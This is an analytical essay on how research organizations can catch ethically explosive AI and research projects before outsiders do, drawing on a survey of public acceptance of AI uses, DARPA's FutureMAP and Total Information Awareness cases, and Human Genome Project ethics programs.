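# How research organizations can detect ethically explosive AI projects before outsiders do

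## What makes an AI project ethically explosive, and what counts as early detection

An ethically explosive AI project is one likely to cause serious public objection on moral grounds once outsiders learn of it, whether or not the objection is justified. Government agencies, universities and companies have all had them. Often nobody involved meant any harm, the work was legal, and the money had gone through the usual approvals before an outsider found out. In 2003, for example, two US senators found out about FutureMAP, a planned Pentagon market for bets on political events in the Middle East. Sometimes the organization's own leaders are blindsided, meaning that they first learn of the project, or of what is objectionable in it, from outsiders.

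Organizations have many mechanisms for finding such projects before outsiders do. Officials who run research programs use their own judgment, ethics committees read applications, companies review sensitive sales, and staff complain. Comparing these mechanisms requires some agreement on what they should find and what counts as finding it in time.

### Explosive, risky, illegal, unpopular

The definition depends on how people will react, whether or not they are right. Research on scandal supports this approach, though it may seem to put public relations in place of ethics. *On Scandal*, by the sociologist Ari Adut, defines scandal as "the disruptive publicity of transgression" and rejects the common view that a scandal is just serious misconduct coming to light. Open secrets can go years without causing a scandal, as when London society knew about Oscar Wilde's sexuality long before the trials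 of 1895 and still celebrated him. Unproved allegations can also cause an enormous scandal. The Whitewater affair eventually led to Bill Clinton's impeachment, though nobody proved the real estate fraud at its origin.

So whether a project is wrong and whether it will cause controversy are separate questions, and an organization needs to ask both. Leaders may decide that a project is right, expect controversy, and go ahead with a defence prepared, but they can't do this for a project they have never heard of. The definition also needs the words "once people outside learn of it", because without them secrecy would count as a remedy.

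Danger is the property people most easily confuse with explosiveness. The consultant Peter Sandman separates them in *Risk = Hazard + Outrage* (1998), where hazard means the death rate and outrage means everything else the public counts as part of risk. Coercion, unfamiliarity, unfairness and distrust of the institution all raise outrage. His earlier list, *Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (1991), includes moral relevance. Sandman calls the correlation between hazard and outrage "incredibly low", but this is a practitioner's judgment, and he gives no figure for it.

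*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 589 US adults about 100 uses of AI, from office chores to launching nuclear weapons. Each participant saw twelve uses, ticked which of five qualities applied to each (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, reducing accountability) and rated it from 1, completely unacceptable, to 7, completely acceptable. The share of people ticking each quality predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. An ordinary risk-benefit assessment leaves out the other three qualities, so it can miss reasons why people find a use unacceptable.

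For example, participants gave an average of 1.50 to a company that deliberately feeds an AI system false training data to make it produce biased results. For uses of this type, which concern how people treat AI systems, the fitted equation starts at 6.44, subtracts 2.01 times the share of people who ticked "risky" and 2.73 times the share who ticked "dishonest", and adjusts for three other qualities. Here 57% ticked risky and 95% ticked dishonest, which lowers the prediction by about 1.1 and 2.6 points. With the other three qualities included, the prediction is 1.56. This item was one of the twenty used to fit the equation, so the close match proves little. The 91.4% figure is a better test, because Eriksson and colleagues calculated it by predicting each use from the other ninety-nine.

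The figure probably still overstates how well the method works, because the same people ticked the qualities and gave the ratings. Someone who dislikes a use may tick "dishonest" out of general disapproval. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the ticks of people who approved and people who disapproved, the five qualities predicted 46.6%, which is much lower but still useful for anticipating an outcry. In the same survey, people with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22). Staff who build AI are presumably among the most experienced, so their own comfort with a project is weak evidence of how outsiders will react.

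Legality is also a poor guide to whether a project is ethically explosive, because many lawful projects would horrify people and some violations, such as a late filing, offend nobody. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) reports that a client asked IBM early in the COVID-19 pandemic to adapt facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's ethics board declined because manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy, a reason that applies whether or not the system was legal.

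Explosive projects are harder to tell apart from merely unpopular ones. A project is explosive when its opponents think nobody should be doing it at all, so improving it would not answer their objections. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults which occupations AI should be allowed to take over, in a survey summarized in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Respondents supported automating 30% of occupations given AI's current abilities, and 58% when they imagined AI that clearly outperformed people at lower cost. Much of the resistance is therefore about quality, which a better product can fix. But for a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, better performance made no difference. Similarly, in the studies in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose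 the AI uses in question, but most of those who did would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial.

Even that line moves. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, people were most accepting of the uses they had most experience with. Familiarity may make people more accepting, or people may take up what they already approve of. If familiarity has some effect, a project can be explosive one year and routine five years later, and any fixed list of forbidden topics will become outdated.

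### Where a project can be caught

A project can be caught at proposal, at funding, while it is running, at publication or release, or when others use the result. Different people hold the power at each stage. The WHO's guidance on dual-use research (work done for a good purpose whose results could also cause serious harm) divides responsibility among scientists, their institutions, funders, publishers, editors and others.

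It is cheapest to catch a project at the proposal stage. Google's cloud unit did so in 2020 when it turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend money to. But a reviewer at that stage knows only what the proposer chose to write down, and funders usually review the same document. While a project runs, staff can see how it affects people. Some projects do all their damage at this stage, like the University of Zurich experiment that posted AI-written arguments to a Reddit forum without telling its users. By the time of release, the money has been spent and the staff want their result. Microsoft had already built its voice-mimicry software when an internal panel began debating it. The debate lasted more than two years and ended in a release with restrictions. Some reviews come years after release. In 2021, Google began reviewing a service that had been sorting photographs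 of faces by emotion since 2015.

Detection is early if, before outsiders find out about a project, someone inside the organization recognizes what they will object to and the concern reaches someone who can stop the project. Catching a problem just before publication meets this modest standard and spares the leaders a surprise, but it is too late for anyone the experiment has already deceived.

### Four outcomes

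That standard has two parts, noticing and telling, and organizations can fail at one without failing at the other. Max Bazerman of Harvard, who studies "predictable surprises", framed the question in the Harvard Gazette (2014) as "did I not notice or did I notice and not act?", and thought the answer was often somewhere in between.

In one invented case, a public health institute pays a laboratory to build a system that phones elderly widows and widowers to remind them to take their pills. They take more of their pills when the system speaks in the voice of their dead spouse, which the laboratory clones from old voicemail messages. Their health improves, and nobody is physically harmed. The case could then develop in four ways.

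- Caught and acted on: a reviewer reading the proposal stops at the voicemail messages and rings the institute's director, who makes the laboratory use a neutral voice. No outsider ever hears about it.
- Seen but not passed up: an engineer checking recordings hears a woman ask her husband where he has been. The engineer tells the head of the laboratory, who promises to think about it and carries on with the trial. The director reads about it in a newspaper.
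- Known to leaders, who went ahead: the head of the laboratory briefs the director, who finds the idea uncomfortable, looks at the pill counts and approves it. The newspaper story is just as bad. The director may be startled by its size, but already knew what was in it.
- Seen by nobody inside: every document calls the cloned voice "personalization", and everyone from the engineer to the director takes that for a technical setting. The director learns what it means when a participant's daughter rings a radio station.

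The director is blindsided in only two of these endings, the one where the engineer's worry gets no further than the head of the laboratory and the one where nobody worried. In the second, the director had signed the paperwork. The signature proves that the director had the facts, but a leader can have the facts without seeing what is objectionable in them.

Studies of accidents divide failures in much the same way. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes three ways warnings fail. In a blind spot, people do not recognize a warning because it does not fit their beliefs. Enron's directors received substantial information about the company's improper transactions but had come to see them as normal business, and authorized many of them. In risk denial, managers notice the warning but discount it. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, four years after its own trial showed that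 patients on the drug were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as those on a competing drug. In structural impediment, somebody sees the problem but the organization's rules and roles get in the way. After foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during its 2003 launch, managers cancelled all three staff requests for pictures of the damage, partly because the requests had not gone through the proper channels.

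Real cases do not fit these categories neatly. The Columbia managers also thought that foam could not do critical damage, so their failure was partly a blind spot. The categories still matter because they need different remedies. More reporting would have helped the director who never heard from the engineer, but it would not have stopped the director who knew and approved. Only somebody else with the power to refuse could have done that.

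Choo also draws on Barry Turner, who analysed 84 British accident inquiry reports and found that disasters develop over long periods in which people fail to notice the warning signs. This gives some reason to think early detection is possible. But inquiries cover only disasters, so they cannot show how often the same signs appeared and no disaster followed.

### Five questions for any mechanism

A mechanism's rules largely determine whether it produces the first of these endings or one of the others, and five questions help identify the rules that matter.

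- Who must submit? If submission is voluntary, reviewers mostly see projects whose own teams already have doubts.
- What triggers review? A trigger is the stated condition that sends a project to review, such as research on human subjects or a sale to the police. Someone has to decide whether the condition applies, and that is often the person who wants the project to go ahead.
- What is in scope? A committee can examine a project with great care and have no authority over the feature that later causes the outcry. If the health institute's reviewers may weigh only physical harm, the dead spouse's voice passes.
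- Who hears the result? Escalation means passing a concern up to someone with the power to stop the project. A finding that goes back only to the project team has not escalated.
- Who can stop the work? An advisory review can only recommend, while a binding one can stop or change the project.

When a review process has gaps in submission, triggers or scope, ethically explosive projects tend to go unrecognized inside the organization. If review results go only to the project team, leaders do not hear the concerns. If the review is purely advisory, leaders can hear every concern and still proceed.

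### Why nobody can compute a success rate

We can't tell from the public record what share of explosive projects each mechanism catches, because an organization that stops a project has little reason to announce it, while one that goes undetected may become news.

The public learned of the refusals at IBM and Google only because ethics chiefs gave interviews to Reuters. For Google's lending project, that was about eleven months after the committee's vote. An executive named Spinelli told Fortune (2021) about cancelling AI projects over ethical concerns at the software company LivePerson and at previous employers he declined to name. The cases that do become public are not a fair sample, because the people describing them choose which to describe.

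Failures leave more of a trace than projects stopped early, in databases such as the AI Incident Database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,460 incidents in that database and lists six filters between an event and an entry. A detectable harm must occur, someone must recognize it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach somebody who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The losses multiply, so if every filter let through 70% of cases (an invented figure), about 12% would reach the database. A project that a committee stopped at the proposal stage would not pass the first filter, because no harm occurred.

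The incidents that do get reported are also unrepresentative. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that the press favours surprising or controversial incidents and that the reports in the AI Incident Database are almost all in English. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), large English-speaking companies are over-represented. The press's preference for controversy distorts counts of harm in general. For ethically explosive projects, it also makes failures unusually visible, which widens the gap between them and the problems that organizations catch early without publicity.

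A hypothetical example shows how little can be learned from public cases about how often an organization detects these projects early. Suppose the public knows of three projects that an organization caught and eight that it missed. The organization may have caught 90 projects, of which 3 became public, and missed 10, of which 8 became public, for a true success rate of 90%. The public record would be the same if it had caught 6, of which 3 became public, and missed 22, of which 8 became public, for a true success rate of 21%.

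Compulsory reporting has not yet filled the gap. Mengesha and colleagues found in May 2026 that only the EU, California and, from 2027, New York had AI-specific duties to report incidents, none of which requires the authorities to publish the reports. A confidential system for reporting near misses, like aviation's, would help. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aviation's mature system with the less standardized practice in healthcare AI and content moderation. An organization that logged its own catches could at least estimate its own rate.

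Even a well-publicized failure can be hard to place among the four outcomes. Once the press reports on a project, a leader who approved it has a strong incentive to deny having known about it. Establishing whether the leader knew takes dated emails, minutes or testimony, which usually become public only through an inquiry, a lawsuit or a leak.

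## DARPA: program managers with wide autonomy

The simplest way to find an ethically explosive project is to trust the person running it to notice. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, depends on this more than most organizations. The Defense Department created it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, and its successes include stealth aircraft and the forerunner of the internet. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its program managers conceive, fund and run research programs, paying companies and universities to do the work.

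### From idea to program

Program managers come from industry and universities and go back after a few years. *Dr. Tony Tether*, a pair of DARPA oral history interviews with the agency's director from 2001 to 2009, gives the usual stay as four to six years. About a quarter of the staff leave each year, so a director who wants to open a new field hires people who are keen on it and lets them think up the programs.

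A manager with an idea has to win over the director of one of DARPA's technical offices and then the director of the agency. Managers prepare by answering a list of questions that George Heilmeier, the director in the mid-1970s, drew up and that DARPA still uses. In paraphrase, they are:

- What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
- How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
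- What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
- Who cares, and what difference will success make?
- What are the risks?
- What will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- What tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

None of these questions asks how the public will react. A conscientious manager could raise the issue under "risks", but the word more naturally suggests ways the technology might fail. The question would be easy to add. ARPA-H, a health research agency that the US government set up on DARPA's model in 2022, asks its managers how people might misperceive or misuse a program.

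At DARPA, attention to public reaction depended on the judgment of the manager and the two directors. Tether made much of that judgment himself, because he took control of the money back from the office directors. He turned down some proposals on moral grounds because they could have helped somebody make biological weapons, though that was not their purpose. Otherwise DARPA deliberately set a low bar, funding ideas with no data behind them as long as they did not obviously break the laws of physics.

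### A market in Middle Eastern politics

FutureMAP (Futures Markets Applied to Prediction) was a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 when a government falls and traders will give 35 cents for it, they are putting the chance at about 35%. FutureMAP was not an AI system. Software would have handled the trades, but the forecasts would have come from people with money at stake. It is still the clearest public case of blindsided leaders, because the deputy secretary of defense told a Senate hearing how and when he had found out about it. The reasons the news hadn't reached him earlier had nothing to do with the technology.

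The best-known part of the program was the Policy Analysis Market, which a small company called Net Exchange was building with economists including Robin Hanson of George Mason University. Hanson writes in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that traders were to forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement, quarter by quarter, in eight countries in and around the Middle East. They would also have forecast some broader figures, including US military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism.

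The designers cared most about combinations of events. The market's website gave an example that combined two questions, whether Jordan's monarchy would fall and whether Iraq's regime would survive a month of war. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney 2004) reproduces the example, which used made-up prices. A contract that paid $1 if both things happened cost 30 cents, and one that paid $1 if the Iraqi regime survived, whatever happened in Jordan, cost 35 cents. Dividing 30 by 35 gives an 86% chance that the monarchy would fall if the Iraqi regime survived the month. If the regime did not survive, the matching prices were 20 and 65 cents, and the chance was 31%. A war planner would want to know about a difference that large, but the example also had traders betting on the fall of an American ally, the king of Jordan.

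The program ran for more than two years before it became a scandal:

- 2001: Michael Foster, who ran a quantum computing program at the National Science Foundation, had persuaded DARPA to pay for research on prediction markets. The first call for proposals went out in May, and by December two firms had won grants for a six-month first phase, at $100,000 each.
- 2002: More money than expected let both firms go on to a second phase, for which DARPA had planned to give one winner $750,000 over two years. DARPA also moved the program into its new Information Awareness Office. The head of that office was John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra scandal.
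- December 19, 2002: DARPA invited proposals for extra studies of up to $100,000 each in a public notice, DARPA's *FutureMAP Program* (2002), which described the planned markets openly.
- March 2003: Fortune reported on the program in its March 3 issue. The list *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market* also includes a television item called "Trading war futures" on March 14 and a front-page Chicago Tribune article about online betting on March 17.
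- May 20, 2003: DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) covered all the work of Poindexter's office. It explained FutureMAP with the example of a biological attack on Israel.
- July 28, 2003: Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the market at a press conference. In a letter to Poindexter, which Scoop's *DARPA's FutureMAP* carried, they quoted the Israeli example back to him and called the project a set of "terrorism betting parlors".
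- July 29, 2003: Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, was testifying to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about Iraq when Senator Barbara Boxer asked him about it. "I learned about it first from the newspaper this morning", he replied, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 108-255*. He expected an announcement ending the program that day, and DARPA made one.
- August 1, 2003: The Washington Post reported on its front page that Poindexter was to leave. He resigned soon afterwards.

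By then the program had cost more than $600,000, The Washington Times (2003) reported. The $8 million that Wyden and Dorgan threatened to block was DARPA's projection for 2004 and 2005, and Foster had received none of it. These sums are small for the Pentagon, which was asking for $169.2 million for the programs of Poindexter's office in 2004 alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*. A rule that sent only expensive projects to senior leaders would not have caught FutureMAP.

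### Public, but unknown to the leadership

Information about the market had been public for seven months before Wolfowitz read about it. In *A Bad Bet on a Futures Market*, published in Fortune, Lewis (2003) mocked his surprise by comparing him to the police captain in *Casablanca* who is shocked to find gambling in a café and then collects his winnings. Congress had also told Wolfowitz's superior, the secretary of defense, to submit the May report with the attorney general and the director of central intelligence. That report, which was to include a description of FutureMAP, was due ten weeks before the scandal.

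None of this shows that Wolfowitz was lying. FutureMAP was one of sixteen component programs in a long report about a different controversy, and a deputy secretary may well not read Fortune or the whole of such a report. Poindexter, Tether, the director of defense research and engineering, and an under secretary were between him and Foster in the chain of command. It is unclear how many of them knew what the market would trade. Publishing a project is no substitute for escalation, because the contractors who read a contract notice and the subscribers who read a magazine aren't responsible for warning a leader.

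The wording would not have alarmed many people anyway. The December notice mentioned "composite securities" and gave the example of a fall in the GDP of "Country X" that coincided with more civil unrest there. Hanson's team had worried mostly about whether the project would work, which is the kind of worry that Heilmeier's questions tend to bring out. They ran laboratory experiments on price manipulation from the start and feared that too few people would trade. In an early trial, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over a few days.

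Several features that caused trouble also came from practical decisions made along the way. In Hanson's summary, the 2001 call was for evidence that markets that worked elsewhere would work on the department's problems. The team narrowed its plans from the whole world to one region because the Economist Intelligence Unit, which was to judge what had happened in each country, charged a high price. It chose a public market because moving money between agencies on the outcome of bets raised legal problems, and no single agency was interested enough to host a market. Net Exchange's president, Charles Polk, added the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as colorful examples in the faint background of a sample screen on the website. A careful ethics review of the original proposal could have missed all of this.

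### Total Information Awareness

It is odder that this office caught leaders by surprise, because it had already caused one scandal. Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a plan for software that would search large collections of data for patterns suggesting a planned terrorist attack. TIA did rely on AI techniques. Its components were meant to extract links among people, places and organizations from news reports and intelligence messages, recognize people at a distance, and translate foreign speech and text. Late in 2002 the press and civil liberties groups attacked it as a system for watching everybody. In February 2003 Congress barred the department from putting it into use without approval, and in May DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness.

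Senior leaders had known about TIA from the beginning. Poindexter pitched it to Tether on a Saturday after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Tether took him to see Pete Aldridge, the under secretary responsible for acquisition and technology. Tether did this because he sensed a "sensitivity", which he explained in DARPA's interview had more to do with Poindexter than with the program. A jury had convicted Poindexter of lying to Congress over Iran-Contra, though an appeals court had overturned the verdict. Aldridge could have stopped the project, but the concern that reached him was mainly about Poindexter, and he approved it.

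At the request of three senators, the department's inspector general, its internal auditor, investigated what happened next. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) found that Aldridge's office had at first exercised limited oversight and had not made DARPA involve the department's experts on policy, privacy and law. DARPA did no privacy impact assessment, a written account of what personal data a system will use and how it will protect them, and none of the three main development contracts required any work on privacy. DARPA argued that the agencies that would one day run the system were responsible for privacy in actual use, since its own tests used only artificial data and intelligence that the government already held lawfully.

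The department had a reasonable defense. The law did not require an assessment for intelligence systems, the auditors found no violation of privacy policy, and DARPA was funding research on privacy protection, including one project projected to cost $13.8 million through 2005. But senior officials had told the press that they might also give the tools to the police, so the auditors thought an assessment would be prudent. They also warned that if the department skipped early checks, it might spend money on a system that needed expensive changes before it could be used. In September 2003, Congress cut off most of the program and ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office.

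An outside panel, the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee, was harsher about DARPA's conduct. The Defense Department had set it up in February 2003 in response to the criticism. At its first meeting, in June, Michael Wynne, who had succeeded Aldridge as acting under secretary, told members that DARPA's people were visionaries but that in this case "the vision exceeded their grasp", according to Nextgov's *DARPA official criticizes DARPA on privacy* (2003). The panel's final report the next year called TIA a "flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends" and concluded that DARPA had "stumbled badly", as quoted in ASIS International's *Digging Deeper Into Data Mining* (2004). The panel complained in part that DARPA had seemed insensitive to privacy and had explained the program badly. Its chairman, Newton Minow, later said that officials had largely ignored the report, according to NPR's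 *Safeguarding Privacy While Mining Data*.

TIA's troubles led the department to set up the outside panel and an internal oversight board before the FutureMAP scandal. The under secretary chaired the board, which first met in February 2003. But both bodies existed to deal with privacy and the handover of TIA's tools. FutureMAP, which the same office was developing, was a market in political forecasts and needed nobody's personal records, so it could have met every privacy standard and still horrified people.

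### The case for leaving managers alone

DARPA's defenders argue that its freedom makes it useful. The military services mostly work on known needs, while DARPA looks for ideas that nobody has asked for. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Tether in 2001 to take the agency back to the days when its director was always on the verge of being fired. Even while disowning FutureMAP, Wolfowitz called the agency "brilliantly imaginative in places where we want them to be imaginative". Freedom also makes DARPA fast. By Tether's account, when a Marine general told him that troops in Fallujah needed to see what was on the next block, DARPA could offer 200 small camera-carrying aircraft it had already developed.

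Program managers stay only a few years, so they have no long-term career at the agency that a failure could damage, and their successors can take programs in new directions. Auditors once traced twenty of DARPA's information technology programs from the 1990s and found that people were using 90% of the resulting products. Tether guessed that perhaps 5% of the programs' original objectives had found a use. If he was roughly right, most of the value came from the freedom to change course, and a committee that held managers to an approved plan would have destroyed that value.

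The same figures are a reason not to rely on a single review at the start, because the project may change so much that the reviewers' judgment no longer applies by the end. Short stays are also a drawback here, because people who leave after four years take with them their memory of what upset the public last time, and somebody else may have to deal with the consequences of their choices.

DARPA's autonomy also depends on support from senior officials. Early in Tether's term, Rumsfeld and Vice President Dick Cheney spent five or six hours hearing about the agency's work and left delighted, which in Tether's view "armor-proofed" it against the rest of the bureaucracy. Without protection from the top, he thought, the agency would sooner or later come under attack. During the TIA affair, Newt Gingrich, the former speaker of the House, passed on a warning from Rumsfeld that Tether was close to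 being fired, and Tether believed he nearly lost the agency. He credited its recovery to the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars that proved popular with voters. A manager who values independence therefore has a selfish reason to warn leaders early, because a scandal puts at risk the protection those leaders provide.

### Stop it, explain it or change it

Hanson thinks the market was cancelled because of a false description. The senators complained about bets on individual terrorist attacks, which the team had not planned to offer. Between the press conference and the cancellation, nobody from Congress asked whether the charge was true or whether the team could drop the offending parts. He recalls that DARPA said nothing. Looney, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, agrees that the critics were somewhat unfair, since most contracts would have concerned topics such as the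 growth of Saudi Arabia's economy. He also rejects the charge that terrorists could have profited from their own attacks, because the limit of about $100 made the stakes too small and terrorists could already bet against airline shares.

But the false description came largely from the government's side. DARPA chose a biological attack on Israel as its example for Congress, and its contractor listed Arafat's assassination on the website. Even the cancellation notice, DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), gave the purpose as using futures markets "to predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks". An accurate account would have done harm too. Senator Hillary Clinton called the project "a futures market in death", a harsh description but one that was hard to refute because the planned contracts included casualty figures.

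Some evidence suggests that explanation helps. According to the abstract reprinted under the title *terrorism futures*, Hanson scored 396 articles about the market on how favorable they were and on six signs of how informed they were, such as length and whether they mentioned somebody with firsthand knowledge. The better-informed articles were more favorable. The economist Bryan Caplan welcomed this at Econlib (2005) as confirmation of his impression that the first reports were the most hostile. But the support is limited, because Hanson had helped design the market and people who write long articles about a canceled government project are probably more curious about it than the average voter or senator. The study cannot show that a good explanation on July 28 would have saved the program.

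TIA is a better test of whether explanation works, because its defenders had time to try it. Tether spoke one to one with more than 50 senators and at least 100 members of the House. Many said they felt better once they understood the program, but still feared that somebody would use the tools on Americans. Explanation couldn't remove that fear, and Tether could only suggest that they pass a law against such use. Explaining FutureMAP would probably have convinced some senators that nobody could get rich from an attack, but others would still have thought it wrong for the Pentagon to run a market that included deaths.

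A leader who had known about FutureMAP in the spring of 2003 would therefore have had good reason to stop it, whatever its merits. The Senate voted that summer to end all funding for Poindexter's office, and a forecasting experiment of a few million dollars did not justify a second fight. Wolfowitz's reaction supports this, though he was answering a hostile senator and knew only what he had read that morning.

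Changing the project looks better than stopping or defending it. Removing Arafat and the North Korean missile from the website would have had no drawback. Looney suggests a version in which only government analysts and a few chosen outsiders could trade. A deputy secretary was far better placed than a small contractor to find an agency to host it and settle the legal problem of moving the money. The forecasts would have been worse, since a market with few traders forecasts poorly, as the trial with the students had already shown. This version might have leaked and caused an outcry anyway. Still, it would have kept the research going without inviting the public to bet on a war.

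Some people still object to betting on such events, but the markets now exist anyway. Commercial platforms such as Kalshi and Polymarket have taken off in recent years, as the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson* notes. Wolfowitz may still have been right to give up in 2003, because people may accept from a private company what they would not accept from the Pentagon.

Tether did become more alert. When an interviewer asked him in 2007 whether DARPA was moving into behavioral or anthropological research, he mentioned a program that could "go south in a real political sense" and said he was watching it very carefully because it might turn into another TIA. He had started asking the question that Heilmeier's list leaves out, but only as a personal habit, and he left the agency in February 2009. DARPA later began assigning ethics advisers to work alongside some of its research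 teams and watch for such problems.

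## ELSI programs and ethics advisers inside research teams

DARPA took the idea of ethics advisers from biology. ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and societal implications of a technology, and the term also refers to programs that study those implications while the technology is still in development. The first such program was part of the Human Genome Project, an international effort between 1990 and 2003 to read the full sequence of human DNA. James Watson, the project's first director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), surprised a press conference in October 1988 by announcing that part of the project's budget would go to studying its effects on society. *Adapt or perish?* recounts how European funders later set up programs partly modelled on this one.

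### Three to five percent of the budget

NIH's genome center gave ELSI research 3% of its budget at first and 5% from 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the Human Genome Project's other main US sponsor, set aside 3% after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials about ELSI funding at a 1989 hearing. By the end of the 1999 fiscal year, the two agencies had spent more than $76 million on ELSI.

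Most of the ELSI money went to outside academics, who applied for grants on topics such as fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, and the history of eugenics. A working group of lawyers, ethicists, geneticists and others steered the grants, ran task forces and coordinated policy proposals, but it had little say over what any particular laboratory did. This suited the dangers the planners had in mind, such as insurers refusing to cover people because of their genes, a problem that laws could help with and that reviewing a sequencing laboratory's plans would not address. The grants also funded a draft genetic privacy act by George Annas of Boston University.

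Critics doubted the program's motives and its independence. Watson said of the program, "It kept us from being attacked", and *Grand Challenges in Global Health* treats the remark as a sign that he first saw it as a way to deflect criticism. The scholars could still do useful work, but a dispute in 1996 showed how little independence they had. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the working group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest and accused the genome center of interfering in its budget and position statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said it needed some limits "because it is not a free-standing commission".

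That description of the group was accurate, and it largely conceded the criticism. Advisers whose budget depends on a project's head are badly placed to warn anyone above that person. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be independent of the genome center and asked why the budget should not be split 50:50. Later that year an outside review found the group's mandate "too broad to be satisfied by any single body", and the group's remaining members resigned. The body that followed in 1997 evaluated the research grants and helped plan future ones.

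### Whose DNA?

During that same dispute, the genome project had an ethical problem of its own. Laboratories shared clone libraries, which are collections of copied fragments of a person's DNA, so that many teams could read the same genome. Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024) reports that in the spring of 1996, project members learned that scientists had built several libraries without any informed consent or ethics review. Records suggest that one used DNA from a dead teenager. Relatives had given the body for research but had never consented to this project in particular.

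Collins and Aristides Patrinos, who led the Energy Department's side of the project, took advice and ordered new libraries from new donors. The problem reached people who could act on it before the public heard about it, so the case meets the standard for early detection, although the project was already six years old.

The replacement went wrong too. The consent form for volunteers in Buffalo, New York, stated that "no more than 10%" of the final sequence was expected to come from any one of them. By 1998 project leaders wanted to take most of it from a single library made from one anonymous man's DNA. Jane Peterson, a program director who worked on the sequencing, found the wording in the form. Collins told colleagues he felt uneasy and asked, "how far can we push this?" The hospital's ethics board voted against contacting the donors again, partly because doing so could endanger the man's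 anonymity. His DNA supplied nearly 75% of the draft sequence published in 2001.

The leaders knew about the objection and went ahead, so more ELSI research on privacy would probably not have changed the outcome. Collins already understood the objection and oversaw the ELSI program himself. The program had nobody with the power to refuse, which might have made a difference.

### A social scientist in the laboratory

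Erik Fisher of Arizona State University placed social scientists and philosophers in laboratories, where they could ask about decisions as researchers made them. He calls this midstream modulation. The term refers to adjusting the choices researchers make after their work is funded and before its results are used. In an early study of a nanotechnology laboratory, Fisher and Roop Mahajan tried only to make researchers aware that they could decide differently. One researcher still changed several decisions, according to *nanotechnology and society*.

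Fisher then ran a larger project, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), funded by the National Science Foundation. It comprised 30 laboratory studies in 13 countries, each meant to last 12 weeks. A visitor, usually a doctoral student, joined each laboratory and went through a set of questions with its researchers about what they were trying to do, what problems had come up, what they could do differently, and whom the work might affect. The researchers alone decided whether to change anything.

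The project's report, which Grantome reproduces, states that researchers came to see their work differently in 93% of the studies. In 66%, or about 20 of the 30, visitors documented practical changes to procedures or research directions. All 11 studies that used the questions frequently recorded such changes, as did about nine of the 11 that used them infrequently, judging by the report's percentages. None of the eight studies that did not use the questions to structure the conversations recorded a change.

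The visitors chose whether to use the questions, which weakens the evidence for what looks like a strong effect. A welcoming laboratory may have made it easier both to hold regular sessions and to make changes. The visitors also recorded the effects of their own visits, and there was no comparison group of laboratories without a visitor.

Many of the changes were modest. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes researchers who started wearing lab coats again after a visitor's presentation and a genetics laboratory that started a newsletter for patients. A researcher at an environmental engineering laboratory had been putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste. He called a visitor's questions "a waste of time" and dismissed the idea that the public might worry. Soon afterwards he stopped putting the material in the municipal waste and called a meeting to decide whether it counted as hazardous,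 but the group could not settle the question.

That is a small example of the early detection an organization would want. People living near the dump might well have objected, and the practice ended before they heard of it. But if one group could not work out the disposal rules, others probably couldn't either, and the researchers were free to decide whether to tell their university or a regulator.

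It is also unclear how long such changes last. A year and a half after one visit, the laboratory's director reported that only some had lasted, and thought those were the ones connected to a student's own research interests. Visitors are also in an awkward position, because laboratories tend to treat them either as hostile outsiders or as insiders who have been won over, according to Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein's *From Affect to Action*.

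### What DARPA asked for and what it did

In 2010 DARPA asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for a framework for thinking about ethical issues in military research. Their committee reported in 2014. *Findings and Recommendations* drew on DARPA's own history, citing the Policy Analysis Market, the best-known part of FutureMAP, as promising research that public objections had ended. It also suggested teaching program managers about Total Information Awareness, because lessons from past mistakes are easily lost when staff turnover is high.

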